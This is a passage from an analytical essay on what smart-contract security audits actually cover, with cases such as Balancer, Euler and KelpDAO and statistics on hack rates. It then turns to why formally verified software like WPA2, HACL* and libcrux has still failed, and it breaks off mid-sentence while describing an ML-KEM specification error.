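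Balancer's list has the October 2021 review also covering the Stable Phantom Pool, while Trail of Bits describes it as a review of Linear Pools. If Balancer's list is right, the auditors wrote down the problem while reviewing an early form of the pool that was later exploited. In September 2022 they reviewed the Composable Stable Pool itself, but the mathematics library was out of scope, as noted under "Coverage Limitations" in the report. That exclusion may not fully explain why they missed the error. In the code that Certora reproduces, the pool drops the fraction before it passes the amounts to the pricing formula, so the first step of the error was visible without the library, although the reviewers would have needed the library to see how much damage that step could do.

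Certora reviewed the same pool type in September 2022, by hand and with its automatic prover. It proved that the shares held by all users never add up to more than the recorded total, and that nobody can create new shares without a matching increase in the pool's assets.

The attackers had no need to create shares from nothing. If *D* is the total value that the formula gives the pool and *S* is the number of shares, then a share is worth *D*/*S*. Certora's properties put limits on how *S* can grow. The tiny swaps left *S* alone and pushed *D* down, which neither property forbids. Certora now names a property that would have caught this:

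> For every operation by a user, *D*/*S* after the operation is at least *D*/*S* before it.

Certora also names a second property, that swapping one token for another and back again should never leave the customer with more than they started with. It says its engineers had replaced the mathematics functions with simpler stand-ins to make the proofs manageable, and that this can hide small rounding errors. The two extra properties are easy to write down once someone has seen the attack. Still, the round-trip property is a natural requirement for an exchange, and Certora proved a version of it, on a simplified pool, for Balancer's version 3, which did not have the flaw.

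Eight of the eleven audits could not have found the flaw in the hacked pools, because they came too early or looked at something else. Counting all eleven therefore greatly overstates the evidence that the pools were safe. If each audit independently had an even chance of finding a given flaw, eleven audits would all miss it once in 2,048 times, while three would all miss it once in eight. Even one in eight understates the risk here, because none of the three remaining audits covered the full path from the rounding to the share price.

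Of the six parts of a label's claim, readers mostly overlooked the object, meaning what was reviewed. They counted the audits as if each covered the whole exchange, but the auditors had reviewed a series of separate components. Readers also overlooked the property checked in Certora's work and the early audits' assumption that nobody would later override the function.

Balancer's core contracts cannot change once they are live, but an audit of them can still become outdated as auditors' knowledge changes. Trail of Bits points out that the industry did not consider rounding a serious danger in 2021, because that year's biggest thefts came from stolen keys and access-control flaws. Thefts through rounding errors became common later, with Hundred Finance in 2023 and Sonne Finance in 2024. The firm rated the arithmetic of Balancer's Linear Pools "Moderate" in 2021, but says it would now rate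 code without a full rounding strategy "Weak".

### Euler: a flaw that arrived with an upgrade

Balancer's attackers exploited a combination that nobody had fully reviewed. A specific review of new code can also fail, as it did at Euler Finance, a lending platform. In March 2023 an attacker took about $197 million from Euler through a function called `donateToReserves`, which Euler had added in a 2022 upgrade, after several earlier audits.

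Euler's borrowers put up deposits as security for their loans, and the contracts normally checked after each action that the deposits still covered the debts. The new function let users give part of their deposits to Euler's reserves without this check. The attacker built up a very large position of deposits and debts, gave away enough of the deposits to make the position insolvent, and then used a second account to take it over. Lending platforms sell the security at a discount to whoever takes over a bad loan. The discount left the second account with more deposits than debts, and the attacker used that account to withdraw other people's money. Apart from the donation, which no honest borrower would have made, each step was an ordinary operation of the platform.

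Omniscia, which had audited other parts of Euler, traced the theft to a function added in an upgrade. Older audits predated the function, so anyone who took them as evidence that Euler was safe had overlooked their version and date. Sherlock had reviewed the upgrade, but its reviewer missed the flaw. Sherlock acknowledged the miss and agreed to pay $4.5 million. Readers who relied on that review overlooked its method, in which a person reads the code within a fixed time and may not notice that a line is missing. The attacker later returned most of the money, for reasons unrelated to the audits.

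### Merlin: operators who could take the money

Merlin, a small exchange on the zkSync network, lost about $1.8 million in April 2023 during the public sale of its token. It had advertised an audit by the security firm CertiK. The exchange's pools gave the address that collected fees unlimited permission to move their tokens, and whoever controlled that address, rather than an outside attacker, used the permission to take the money. CertiK blamed rogue developers and pointed out that its report had warned of centralised control over the contracts.

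An auditor can find such a power by reading the code, and CertiK had found this one. But the code cannot show whether the people who hold the power are honest. The label therefore rested on the assumption that the operators would not rob their customers, which was what customers most needed to know. Customers may have taken the badge as evidence that the people behind the project were trustworthy. New projects with unknown developers have the most to gain from that misreading, and honest ones cannot easily distinguish themselves from dishonest ones.

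Even a contract with a trustworthy operator can be exploited if thieves steal the operator's keys. Resolv, which issues a token meant to be worth one dollar, lost $25 million this way on 22 March 2026. According to QuillAudits' summary of Resolv's post-mortem, attackers broke into the company's systems and created 80 million tokens. Rekt's *Resolv Labs* explains that one key, kept on a cloud service, could authorise new tokens, and that the contract set no limit on how many. Cointegrity's *A Deepdive into the Resolv Labs Hack* reports that the first fraudulent request produced 50 million tokens from a deposit of about $100,000. It also claims that Resolv had been through eighteen audits and had left unfixed a finding about the missing limit. If so, Resolv resembles Merlin, where the audit report also contained a warning that the label omitted. This claim comes from a newsletter and needs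 checking against the audit report.

### KelpDAO: a setting that nobody audited

In 2026, attackers took $292 million from KelpDAO without using any known bug in a smart contract. Kelp issues rsETH, a token that represents Ether that is earning interest for its owners. People could move rsETH between blockchains across a bridge, which held the original tokens in a contract on Ethereum and released them when a message arrived that someone had locked up the same number on another chain. Kelp built the bridge on LayerZero's messaging system, in which independent verifiers confirm that each message is genuine. Each project chooses how many verifiers have to agree.

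Kelp's bridge required approval from one verifier, which LayerZero Labs ran. According to the company's *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026), attackers tricked one of its developers on 6 March, stole login keys and worked their way to the servers that the verifier relied on for information about other blockchains. Security firms attribute the operation to a North Korean group. On 18 April the compromised servers supported a false message that somebody had locked up 116,500 rsETH on the Unichain network. The verifier approved the message, and the bridge contract released the tokens, as its programmers had designed it to do with approved messages.

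The damage spread to the lending platform Aave, which had no part in the bridge. According to OpenZeppelin, the attackers deposited 89,567 of the stolen tokens with Aave and borrowed $190 million against them. Aave's contracts also worked as written, accepting as collateral a token whose backing had just disappeared.

KernelDAO, the organisation behind Kelp, names four auditors on its *Audits* page who "have thoroughly evaluated the protocol's security and functionality". One of them, Sigma Prime, described a narrower scope in its *June Upgrades Security Assessment*, a review of changes from June 2025 that was "strictly limited" to changes to listed files between two commits. Sigma Prime also wrote a *Kelp DAO rsETH Adapter Security Assessment Report* (2024), and an adapter is the kind of contract that later released the money. Even a flawless review of that contract would have found that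 it obeyed its verifier. The weakness was in a setting, `requiredDVNCount = 1`, which Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) places outside the scope of the audits.

Readers again overlooked an assumption, here that a single verifier would never approve a false message. LayerZero reported that Kelp had earlier required two verifiers and cut the number to one, according to The Defiant's *LayerZero's Incident Report Says Kelp Downgraded From 2-of-2 to 1-of-1 DVN*, while Kelp says that LayerZero approved the arrangement. LayerZero at first blamed the single-verifier setup in its *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), but later accepted that it had been wrong to let its verifier act alone for high-value transfers, according to The Defiant's *LayerZero Admits Mistake in 1/1 DVN Setup Tied to $292M Kelp Hack*. If Kelp did reduce the number, an auditor who checked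 the setting at the outset could have correctly approved it, and that approval would have become outdated without any change to the code.

OpenZeppelin argues that no audit would have caught the problem, because audits do not typically examine settings, servers or the choice of outside services. That is true of the usual audit, but an auditor engaged to look at the bridge as a whole could have raised it. The number of verifiers can be read on a public blockchain in minutes, and LayerZero's own guidance recommended several. Leaving such checks out is a choice about scope, since clients mostly don't buy them and auditors mostly don't include them. OpenZeppelin sells continuous reviews that would cover these settings, and Runtime Verification sells formal models of whole systems, so both firms have a commercial reason to say that ordinary audits cannot fill the gap.

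### Was code the problem?

Some developers think most thefts now resemble Kelp's or Resolv's more than Balancer's. In May 2026 a thief used a stolen key to create 5.4 trillion Stake DAO tokens, but made only about $91,000. Protos' *Stake DAO hit by hack as DeFi security confidence hits new low* reports that hours before the theft, OpenZeppelin co-founder Manuel Aráoz had called all of DeFi "unsafe" because AI coding agents could now find flaws in even the most established contracts. Marc Zeller, a former Aave delegate, replied that most losses come from badly chosen settings, failing collateral and poor key security. A developer known as banteg largely agreed with Zeller about the recent hacks.

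The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Aráoz was making a forecast about code that has so far held up, while Zeller was describing past losses. If Zeller is right, an audit limited to contract code misses the larger share of the risk. If Aráoz is also right, the code that audits do examine will become riskier too, and a label from 2021 will be out of date sooner than readers expect.

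On 13 October 2026, somebody created 19 million unauthorised THEO tokens on the Base network, and the price fell by 92% within a day. Halborn, CertiK and Avelar Labs had all reviewed the project, according to Chowdhary (2026) in *THEO hack*. Chowdhary treats the theft as a problem of scope, since audits often leave out the bridges that carry tokens between networks. That may be correct, but the day after the theft nobody had confirmed the cause, and the suspected bridge exploit could still turn out to be a missed bug in code that one of the three firms had reviewed. The failure can't be compared with the six parts of the claim until the cause is known.

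### What the auditors promised

After a theft, auditors usually reply that an audit never promised the absence of bugs, and their documents support this. ChainSecurity's *KernelDAO Kernel Audit*, a report on another product from the organisation behind Kelp, warns that audits "are time-boxed and cannot uncover all vulnerabilities". Trail of Bits recorded what it had left out of the 2022 review. Brener and colleagues add that audits prevent losses that nobody hears about, and that OpenZeppelin alone has found more than 700 critical and high-severity flaws before launch. This is some evidence that audits help, but OpenZeppelin rates the severity itself, and investors can't tell from the count how many flaws remain. Measuring how much an audit lowers the chance of a theft would require failure rates.

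Brener and colleagues also concede that clients often commission audits as isolated reviews, so knowledge of the code is lost as the code changes. This happened at Balancer, where the early auditors knew that the rounding was safe only under a certain condition, and developers working on a different contract broke that condition a few months later.

The projects described their audits less carefully than the auditors did. Balancer's list of audits in its code repository, where programmers would look, warns that "Audits are not a guarantee of correctness" and that some contracts changed after their audits. But the public documentation, Balancer's *Security*, has no such warning and says that Balancer "has completed full audits" with the four firms. The word "full" is wrong for the review that excluded the mathematics library and for ABDK, whose only audit on the list covered a component that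 controls permissions. The same page does list the scope and date of each audit and link to the reports. An investor who followed the right link could have found that the library was excluded, though it would have taken a programmer to see why that mattered.

Kelp's wording, "thoroughly evaluated the protocol's security", was worse because it presented reviews of listed files as a judgement on the whole system, which included the bridge's dependence on one verifier. Merlin displayed the name of a firm whose report had warned about the same power that was used to empty Merlin's pools.

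Auditors are partly responsible for this too. OpenZeppelin, for one, promotes audits to clients as a way to win users. ChainSecurity's report concludes that the code "provides a good level of security" a few lines above its warning, and a client could easily quote that phrase alone in its marketing.

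## How much does an audit lower the risk?

Balancer, Euler and Merlin all had audits and still lost their users' money, but a list of such cases can't show how much an audit lowers the risk. A researcher also has to count the audited projects that weren't robbed, and then count how many projects without an audit were robbed and how many weren't.

In *SoK*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2022) took 776 DeFi projects from the tracking website DeFiLlama and matched them with a list of attacks up to the end of April 2022. The projects were on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain, another large blockchain.

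| | Projects | Suffered an attack | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited | 563 | 23 | 4.1% |
| Not audited | 213 | 33 | 15.5% |
| All | 776 | 56 | 7.2% |

Audited projects suffered attacks about a quarter as often. Zhou and colleagues write that an audit can lower the chance of an exploit by a factor of four, but call this a rough approximation because so few attacks matched a project on the list. Sampling error alone would allow any factor from about 2.3 to 6.3. The attacks were also not independent. In May 2021 a thief robbed PancakeBunny, and within two weeks three projects that had copied it lost money in much the same way, so a single flaw can add several cases to one row of the table. The gap is still too large to be an accident, but that doesn't show that the audits caused it.

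### Figures that leave out the other projects

Many published figures cover only hacked projects, which isn't enough to tell whether audited projects are hacked less often. In the table above, 33 of the 56 hacked projects (59%) had no audit. Unaudited projects make up just 27% of the list, so they were hacked more often than audited ones. If 59% of all the listed projects had no audit, the two groups would have been hacked at the same rate.

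A short formula connects the two shares. Let *h* be the audited share of hacked projects and *a* the audited share of all projects. If *H* of *N* projects suffer a hack, the rate is *hH*/*aN* for audited projects and (1 − *h*)*H*/(1 − *a*)*N* for the rest. Dividing one by the other cancels *H* and *N*, which leaves the relative risk:

> *R* = [*h* / (1 − *h*)] ÷ [*a* / (1 − *a*)]

For the 776 projects, *h* is 41% and *a* is 73%, so *R* is 0.26, which is again a factor of about four. Calculating *R* requires both *h* and *a*.

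People also make the opposite mistake of concluding that audits barely lower the risk. *The Audit Paradox* (Carlos (Bloqarl), 2026), a security vendor's blog post, reports that 91.96% of hacked contracts had been audited and concludes that audited contracts get hacked "nearly as often as unaudited ones". That follows only if about 92% of comparable contracts have been audited. If 80% have been, audited contracts are hacked nearly three times as often as unaudited ones, and if 98% have been, about a quarter as often.

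Beyer (2026), in *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security*, used a longer record, covering 218 thefts between January 2022 and March 2026. In 105 of them (48%), the victim had at least one public audit. Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Smart Contracts*, found that 46% of 4,108 DeFi projects had been audited before launch. If the same share of all projects had an audit, *R* would be about 1.1, and audits would seem not to lower the risk. If the share were 73%, as in the earlier sample, *R* would be 0.35, and audits would seem to prevent two-thirds of thefts. Neither result is an estimate, because the three samples cover different sorts of project, but the difference shows how little we can conclude from the 48% alone.

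The audited share of victims also changes a lot from year to year. Beyer counts 37 audited victims out of 53 in 2023 and 17 out of 59 in 2025. If the audited share of all projects had stayed at 73%, *R* would have fallen from 0.87 to 0.15 in two years. It is much more plausible that thieves turned to other kinds of victim than that audits became nearly six times as effective.

Counting money instead of projects makes the shares even less stable. Audited victims account for about 55% of the losses in the same record, but a third of the audited losses come from one theft, of $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit. Without it, the audited share is 45%. Bybit counts as audited because somebody had audited the underlying contract, although the thieves tricked people into approving a transfer through an interface that nobody had audited.

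Beyer, who works for the audit firm Oak Security, argues that these figures don't show audits to be ineffective. He is right, but for the same reason they can't support his own description of audits as "narrowly effective". In *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset*, Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović (2026) found a public audit for 68 of 135 victims in the first half of 2026 and could not determine whether another 32 had been audited, so the audited share is between 50% and 74%. They state that their data cannot measure how well audits work, since it includes only victims.

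### Which projects buy audits

Even a full count can mislead, because projects that hold more money attract more thieves and also have more reason to pay for an audit. The following invented example has 2,000 projects, half of them large, and an audit halves every project's risk.

| | Audited | Hacked | Rate | Not audited | Hacked | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 800 | 80 | 10% | 200 | 40 | 20% |
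| Small | 200 | 2 | 1% | 800 | 16 | 2% |
| All | 1,000 | 82 | 8.2% | 1,000 | 56 | 5.6% |

In the bottom row, audited projects fail more often than unaudited ones, simply because most of them are large.

Landsman and colleagues found this pattern in real projects. Projects that depended on prices from outside the blockchain, which thieves can sometimes manipulate, were about 7 percentage points more likely to hire a leading audit firm and 9 points more likely to hire a smaller one. Projects on several blockchains, and those with more funding or more social media followers, were also more likely to buy an audit. In an initial comparison, audited projects suffered more hacks than unaudited ones, and the clients of leading firms did worst. The researchers compare this to police stations, which are more common in neighbourhoods with a lot of crime but do not cause it.

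Selection can also make audits look more effective than they are. Careful teams are more likely to pay for an audit, and they also write better code and guard their keys.

The timing of the count matters too. Zhou and colleagues checked in June 2022, after the attacks, which projects had been audited. A project that collapsed in its third month had little time to get an audit, so it would usually count as unaudited, which makes audits look more effective. A project that survived a hack and then hired an auditor would count as audited, which makes audits look less effective. Landsman and colleagues confirm that projects often get audited after a hack. They avoid the timing problem by counting only audits done before launch, which may partly explain why their first comparison gave the opposite result.

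The raw correlation has nevertheless found its way into risk ratings. *ASRI* (2026) describes an index of risk in crypto markets whose component for smart contracts is

> 100 × (1 − audited projects / all projects)

counting only projects that hold money. The design also includes the age of the code and past exploits, but the working version leaves them out, and the paper cites a "strong correlation" between missing audits and exploits as its reason for relying on audits alone. If the audited share rose from 46% to 73%, this score would fall from 54 to 27, even if every new audit were a two-day review of three files. Exponential, a start-up that develops risk ratings, also found that projects without a published audit were far more likely to fail, according to DL News' *This firm studied DeFi hacks and found riskier protocols share one trait*.

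### Comparing similar projects

To deal with selection, Landsman and colleagues first matched each audited project with an unaudited one of similar size, design and funding. Their main outcome was whether a project was hacked within six months of launch, which happened to 4% of them. Nearly 80% of hacks came in that period, but it excludes later thefts like Balancer's. In the matched sample, the odds of a hack were about 16% higher for audited projects, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Matching can account only for recorded characteristics, which did not include how careful the programmers were.

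The researchers then looked for an event that led some projects to buy audits for reasons unrelated to their own risk. In August 2022, the FBI advised investors to check whether a DeFi project had an independent code audit. The researchers expected this to matter most for projects whose token holders vote on decisions, and the audit rate of such projects did rise by about 11 percentage points relative to others. If audits prevent hacks, these projects should then have had fewer hacks, but the researchers found no significant change.

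This test is too weak to settle much. Only 8% of the projects, about 330, let token holders vote, so the FBI's advice can have changed the decisions of at most 37 of them. At a 4% hack rate, one or two of those 37 would be expected to suffer a hack. Even if audits had prevented every such hack, the effect would have been very hard to detect.

The matched comparison is more informative. If the matched groups were as large as the whole sample's audited and unaudited halves, and 4% of projects were hacked overall, the margin of error on the difference would be about 1.2 percentage points. A smaller matched sample would have a wider margin. A fall from 4.5% to 3.5% could therefore go unnoticed. A fourfold difference, roughly 6.1% against 1.5%, would be hard to miss unless audited projects were much riskier in ways that the matching left out. Landsman and colleagues summarise their result as audits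 not reducing the likelihood of breaches on average. A more cautious conclusion is that the average audit before launch probably doesn't cut the risk to a quarter but may still reduce it modestly.

They also report that hiring a leading firm rather than a smaller one lowers the risk, but the evidence for this is mixed. One correction for selection showed no difference between the two. Another test used the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which gave programmers a cheap way to check their own code. Teams with a public code repository became 17 percentage points less likely to hire a leading firm, and a rise in hacks against them is attributed to that change.

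There are two reasons to doubt this result. First, the estimated effect of a leading firm is −1.71, which in the paper's printed linear equation means an impossible 171-percentage-point drop in the probability of a hack. Second, ChatGPT may have affected hacks directly, since thieves could use it to search published code for flaws. Teams with public repositories would then have suffered more hacks whoever audited them, and the test would wrongly count the difference as an effect of the auditors. A further test, based on how projects were spread across blockchains, also favoured leading firms. But "leading" here means having one of the three largest market shares, and CertiK, which audited Merlin, was often among them.

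Bug bounties, which pay outside researchers to report flaws in a project's live code, seem to do better. In a plain regression, projects with a bounty programme were slightly less likely to be hacked (by 0.4 percentage points). The version that uses the release of ChatGPT gives a fall of 28 points, which is again too large to believe, since only 4% of projects are hacked in their first six months. A bounty does at least cover the code that is running now, including any changes made since a pre-launch audit.

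### One audit and four audits

An example shows what audits could achieve under different conditions. All its numbers are invented. A project has a 10% chance of losing its users' money within a year. Flaws in the code account for 7.5 points of this, and stolen keys, bad settings and dishonest operators account for the other 2.5. An auditor catches 60% of the code flaws, the developers repair them, and the remaining flaws are as dangerous as the ones that went. The yearly risk is now

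> 7.5 × 0.4 + 2.5 = 3 + 2.5 = 5.5%

Suppose that four firms audit the same code and each has a 60% chance of catching any given flaw, regardless of what the others catch. A flaw then survives all four audits with probability 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%:

> 7.5 × 0.026 + 2.5 ≈ 0.2 + 2.5 = 2.7%

A reader who forgot the 2.5 points and applied the same arithmetic to the whole 10% would get 0.3%, about a tenth of the true figure.

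The 2.7% figure assumes that the four audits are independent and cover the same code. The table compares it with two other cases. In one, no reviewer notices a particular group of flaws, which makes up 1.5 of the 7.5 points, and each audit catches 75% of the other flaws, so one audit still catches 60% overall. In the other, shown in the last column, each audit covers a different quarter of the code and catches 60% of the flaws there.

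| Audits | Independent, same code | Shared blind spot | Different quarters of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 5.5% | 5.5% | 8.9% |
| 2 | 3.7% | 4.4% | 7.8% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 4.1% | 6.6% |
| 4 | 2.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% |

The third and fourth audits barely lower the risk if the auditors share a blind spot. If all four firms caught the same 60%, the risk would stay at 5.5% however many of them a project hired. Auditors learn from the same past thefts and use similar tools, so they probably share quite a few blind spots, as the industry did with rounding errors in 2021. Blockworks' *Latest DeFi exploits show audits are no guarantee* describes two thefts from 2023 that fit this pattern. Trail of Bits and Hats Finance both audited the stablecoin project Raft and missed the flaw that let a thief create unlimited tokens. An independent researcher, an audit firm and the entrants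 in an audit competition had all reviewed the exchange KyberSwap, and they are about as varied a group as a project can hire.

Four audits that each cover a different quarter of the code lower the risk to 5.5%, the same as one audit of all of it. If two of the four cover the same quarter and no audit covers one of the others, the risk is about 6.2%, so the four audits protect users less than a single complete one. Most of Balancer's eleven audits covered only part of its code.

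The example also assumes that developers repair every flaw auditors find. Feng, Hitsch and colleagues (2023) list follow-up on findings as a limitation of DeFi audits. If developers repaired only 80% of the flaws found, one audit would remove 48% of the code risk instead of 60%, and the yearly risk would be 6.4%.

The 60% catch rate is an assumption, and a real rate is hard to measure because nobody knows how many flaws the auditors missed. A client could estimate it by hiring two firms to audit the same version of the code. Suppose one firm finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The first firm has caught 6 of the second firm's 10, which suggests that it catches about 60% of all flaws and that there are about 20 in total. But this calculation leaves out flaws that neither firm would ever notice, so if the firms share a blind spot, the estimated catch rate is too high.

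Catching most flaws also may not prevent many thefts. Perez and Livshits, whom Beyer cites, found that thieves had exploited fewer than 2% of 23,327 contracts that analysis tools had flagged as vulnerable. An auditor could remove hundreds of flaws that no thief would have used and miss one that a thief later exploits.

The evidence is better on how the risk divides between code and everything else. In the record of 218 thefts, 69 (32%) came from stolen keys, phishing, compromised suppliers or manipulated votes, and these caused half of the losses. The invented example put a quarter of the risk outside the code, which is close to the share of thefts but too low for the share of losses. The outside share is larger among audited victims in 2026. Gattermayer and colleagues could compare the path of the theft with the scope of the audits in 66 cases, and in 46 of them (70%), including KelpDAO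 and Resolv, the path lay outside every audit.

It is tempting to read the 70% as a sign that audits look in the wrong place. But good audits would also push this share up, because they remove the thefts that would have been inside their scope. In the invented example, the part outside the code is 25% of the risk before any audit, 45% after one and 93% after four independent ones. The 70% could therefore come from thorough audits, or from code that was never the main danger. (Gattermayer's firm sells reviews that extend beyond the agreed scope, so it has an interest in the second reading.)

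Finally, an audit can also raise risk. Landsman and colleagues cite earlier research in which audits were associated with higher token prices and larger deposits, and a project with larger deposits is worth more to a thief. If the announcement of one audit attracted enough money to make every remaining danger 1.5 times as likely, the 5.5% in the example would become about 8.3%. Users would then be only a little safer than without the audit, even though the code was much better.

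## How can software that has been proved correct still fail?

Software with formal proofs has crashed, returned wrong results and failed to decrypt people's messages. These failures occurred even though a formal proof covers every input, so it can't miss a case the way an auditor can overlook a fault in a line of code. The best evidence comes from cryptographic libraries, which other programs call to encrypt and sign data. These libraries suit formal verification well because their algorithms are short and a public standard usually defines what each one must compute.

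A proof is one stage in a chain that runs from what people want to what a processor does:

1. Somebody decides what the software should do.
2. An expert writes this down as a specification.
3. A person or a program writes a proof that the code meets the specification. The proof is often about a translation of the code into a language made for proofs.
4. A proof checker confirms each step.
5. A compiler turns the code into instructions for a particular processor.
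6. Other code, usually without proofs, prepares the inputs and uses the results.
7. The processor carries out the instructions.

The verification boundary separates code that a proof covers from code that people trust without one. Failures have occurred on both sides of that boundary, at every stage from the second onwards.

### A proof of the wrong property

The WPA2 standard protected most Wi-Fi networks in the 2010s. When a device joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a secret key. He, Sundararajan and colleagues published a security proof of this handshake in 2005. In 2017 Vanhoef and Piessens presented KRACK, an attack on the handshake that worked against nearly every Wi-Fi device.

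After the third message, the device installs the key and numbers its packets from the start. The key and the packet number together produce a stream of random-looking bits, which the device mixes with the data to scramble it. If the access point gets no reply to its third message, it sends that message again. An attacker who blocks the reply can therefore make the device install the same key a second time and restart its numbering, so that two packets, *P*₁ and *P*₂, use the same stream *K*. Writing ⊕ for the mixing operation, which undoes itself when applied twice, the attacker can combine the two scrambled packets:

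> (*P*₁ ⊕ *K*) ⊕ (*P*₂ ⊕ *K*) = *P*₁ ⊕ *P*₂

The key cancels out, and an attacker who can guess one packet can read the other. The 2005 proof is still valid. It established that the key stays secret and that both parties are who they claim to be, and both remain true during the attack. But its model did not include installing the key, so it could not express the rule that a device should install a key only once.

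Specifications can also contain plain mistakes. HACL* is a cryptographic library that researchers at Inria, Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University wrote in F*, a language for programs and proofs. Firefox and Linux use code generated from it. Bhargavan (2026), one of the people behind HACL*, describes its record since 2017 in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. The team twice found an error in a specification and had to change both the code and the proofs, because the earlier proofs had shown that the code matched an incorrect specification.

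Software that has been proved correct can still fail if its specification doesn't match the real world. The essay *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* calls this mismatch the "world-spec gap". A proof closes only the gap between the specification and the code.

### Between the proof and the processor

Software that has been proved correct can still fail if there are mistakes in the specification, in the tools that checked the proof, or in the unproved code around it. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified systems that run across several computers and keep their data consistent. Eleven were in the thin layer of code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools.

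Another weak point is the translation into the proof language. Cryspen's tool hax translates Rust programs into F*. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) presents five short cryptographic programs that show where hax loses something that matters for security. In one, a number can grow too large for its storage. A Rust program compiled for testing stops when this happens, but one compiled for release normally carries on with a wrong number. Hax models the testing behaviour, so a proof can establish that the program either gives the right answer or stops, even though the released program can carry on with a wrong number. Another program uses a hax feature that lets a programmer declare a fact without proving it. If the declared fact is false, it can contradict the rest of the code, and a contradiction allows anything to be proved.

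*The Verification Facade*, a post from Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, reports that the F* checker fully accepted three of the five programs and rejected the other two for an unrelated reason. Kobeissi built these programs to make a point and did not find them in use. The post also acknowledges that hax gives real guarantees for simple loops and arithmetic with clear limits, which make up much of a cryptographic algorithm.

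Compilers cause a different problem. Cryptographic code has to take the same time whatever the secret key is, because an attacker who can measure small timing differences may work out the key. Programmers therefore avoid branches that depend on the key, but a compiler may put one back in to make the program faster. Bhargavan says that this problem affects Cryspen's library libcrux, as it does other libraries, and that Cryspen does not prove that the compiled program is free of such leaks.

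Proving properties of the machine code itself removes the need to trust the compiler. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) did this for the reference implementation of the protocol behind the messaging app Signal. Their AI system produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust. Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental library that language models wrote entirely in assembly (a readable form of machine code), does the same for six types of processor and includes proofs of constant running time.

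The processor itself may still differ from its model. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, give two examples. Most models assume that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it, but in the row-hammer attack, rapid access to one row of memory flips bits in the next. The Spectre attack exploits processors that guess which way a program will branch and run ahead. In the code

```
if (i < ARRAY_LEN) { r = a[i]; }
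```

a processor may read beyond the end of the array before it has finished the comparison. It then discards the result but leaves a trace in its fast memory, which an attacker can detect. A proof from 2017 that this code touches only certain parts of that memory would have been correct about the model and wrong about most computers on sale.

### The code around the proof

Proofs often cover less code than a reader would expect. *Pre-QED* (2026) shows this with a small library that opens a block of data, reads from it and closes it. Developers commonly test such a library with a harness, a short program that passes inputs to it. In the example, the harness opens the data, reads up to 64 bytes once and closes it. An automatic tool proved that this program never crashes on any input up to 64 megabytes. The library still has a bug, because its read function limits each request to the total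 length of the data instead of the length that remains. With 100 bytes of data, a second read of 64 bytes passes the check, since 64 is less than 100, but runs 28 bytes past the end. The proof does not cover this case because the harness reads only once.

The same kind of gap appears in stronger projects. A theorem about lean-zip, a compression program written in the proof language Lean, guarantees that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. A researcher who tested it with random inputs in 2026 reported no memory fault in the proved code. The faults were in Lean's runtime, the supporting code inside every compiled Lean program, and in lean-zip's archive reader, which had no proof.

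Libraries also tend to have several versions of the same algorithm, and a proof may cover only some of them. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports an AI system that produced proofs for a production library, given a trusted statement of what the code should do. For one library, the proofs cover the portable version, which runs on any processor, but not the faster versions for processors that can handle several numbers at once. Libraries usually pick the faster version when they can, so a laptop may never run the proved code.

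### The dispute over libcrux

libcrux had nearly all of these problems. Cryspen, which Bhargavan co-founded, wrote it in Rust and reused code from HACL*. On its *libcrux* page, Cryspen calls it "The Formally Verified Cryptography Library". A few lines down, Cryspen says that libcrux is in pre-release and asks anyone who wants to use it in a finished product to contact the maintainers first.

In November 2025 Filippo Valsorda reported that Cryspen's libcrux library produced different keys and signatures from the same starting value on an Apple machine and on a Linux server with an ARM processor. The fault was in a substitute routine, never proved correct, for processors that lack certain instructions. Cryspen fixed it. In *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography*, published on 5 February 2026, Symbolic Software complained that Cryspen never announced the bug and that the only security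 notice came from an outside developer. The post also described four new defects in libcrux and in hpke-rs, a related Cryspen library for encrypting messages.

One of the four shows what can go wrong outside the boundary. Each message that hpke-rs encrypts needs a number, called a nonce, that never repeats under the same key. The library counted messages with a 32-bit number, which can't go above about 4.3 billion, but its overflow check used a higher limit. In released programs the count would return to zero and the nonces would repeat, which is the same failure as in KRACK. This would take 50 days at 1,000 messages a second in one session, so few users were in danger, but the published standard requires the check and the repair took one line. No proof about the encryption algorithm could have caught the bug, because the algorithm correctly encrypts with whatever nonce it receives.

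Bhargavan replied on 12 February. He admitted that he had introduced the bug in the substitute routine himself, and he mentioned a second one in an unproved wrapper around HACL* code. He then wrote that "so far, no bugs have been found in the verified code" and that he would be interested to hear of any. That claim was consistent with the post of 5 February, which described its four findings as defects that formal verification is not designed to catch. But he did not mention the nonce bug.

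Symbolic Software answered the same day in a post now called *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), which reports two errors in specifications and one in a proof. Five days later, Symbolic Software reported another wrong specification. The latest revision of Kobeissi's paper *Verification Theatre* (2026), dated 25 June, counts thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. Anyone who compares that count with Bhargavan's sentence without checking the dates will wrongly conclude that he denied findings that had already been reported.

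The company's name has also become confusing. In February, Cryspen published the libraries and Bhargavan wrote for Cryspen. Cryspen's *Announcing CE Labs* (2026) introduced CE Labs as a spin-off for cryptographic engineering on 25 June, the day of the paper's last revision. That revision and the current copies of the posts say "CE Labs" throughout, although CE Labs did not exist in February. By October, Cryspen had renamed itself pereq.

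### A wrong constant and a false lemma

The first error in the specifications concerns ML-KEM, a standard method for two computers to agree on a secret key that even a quantum computer should not be able to work out. ML-KEM uses whole numbers from 0 to 3,328. To save space, it compresses them to *d* bits and later expands them again. For a compressed number *y*, the standard defines the expanded number as

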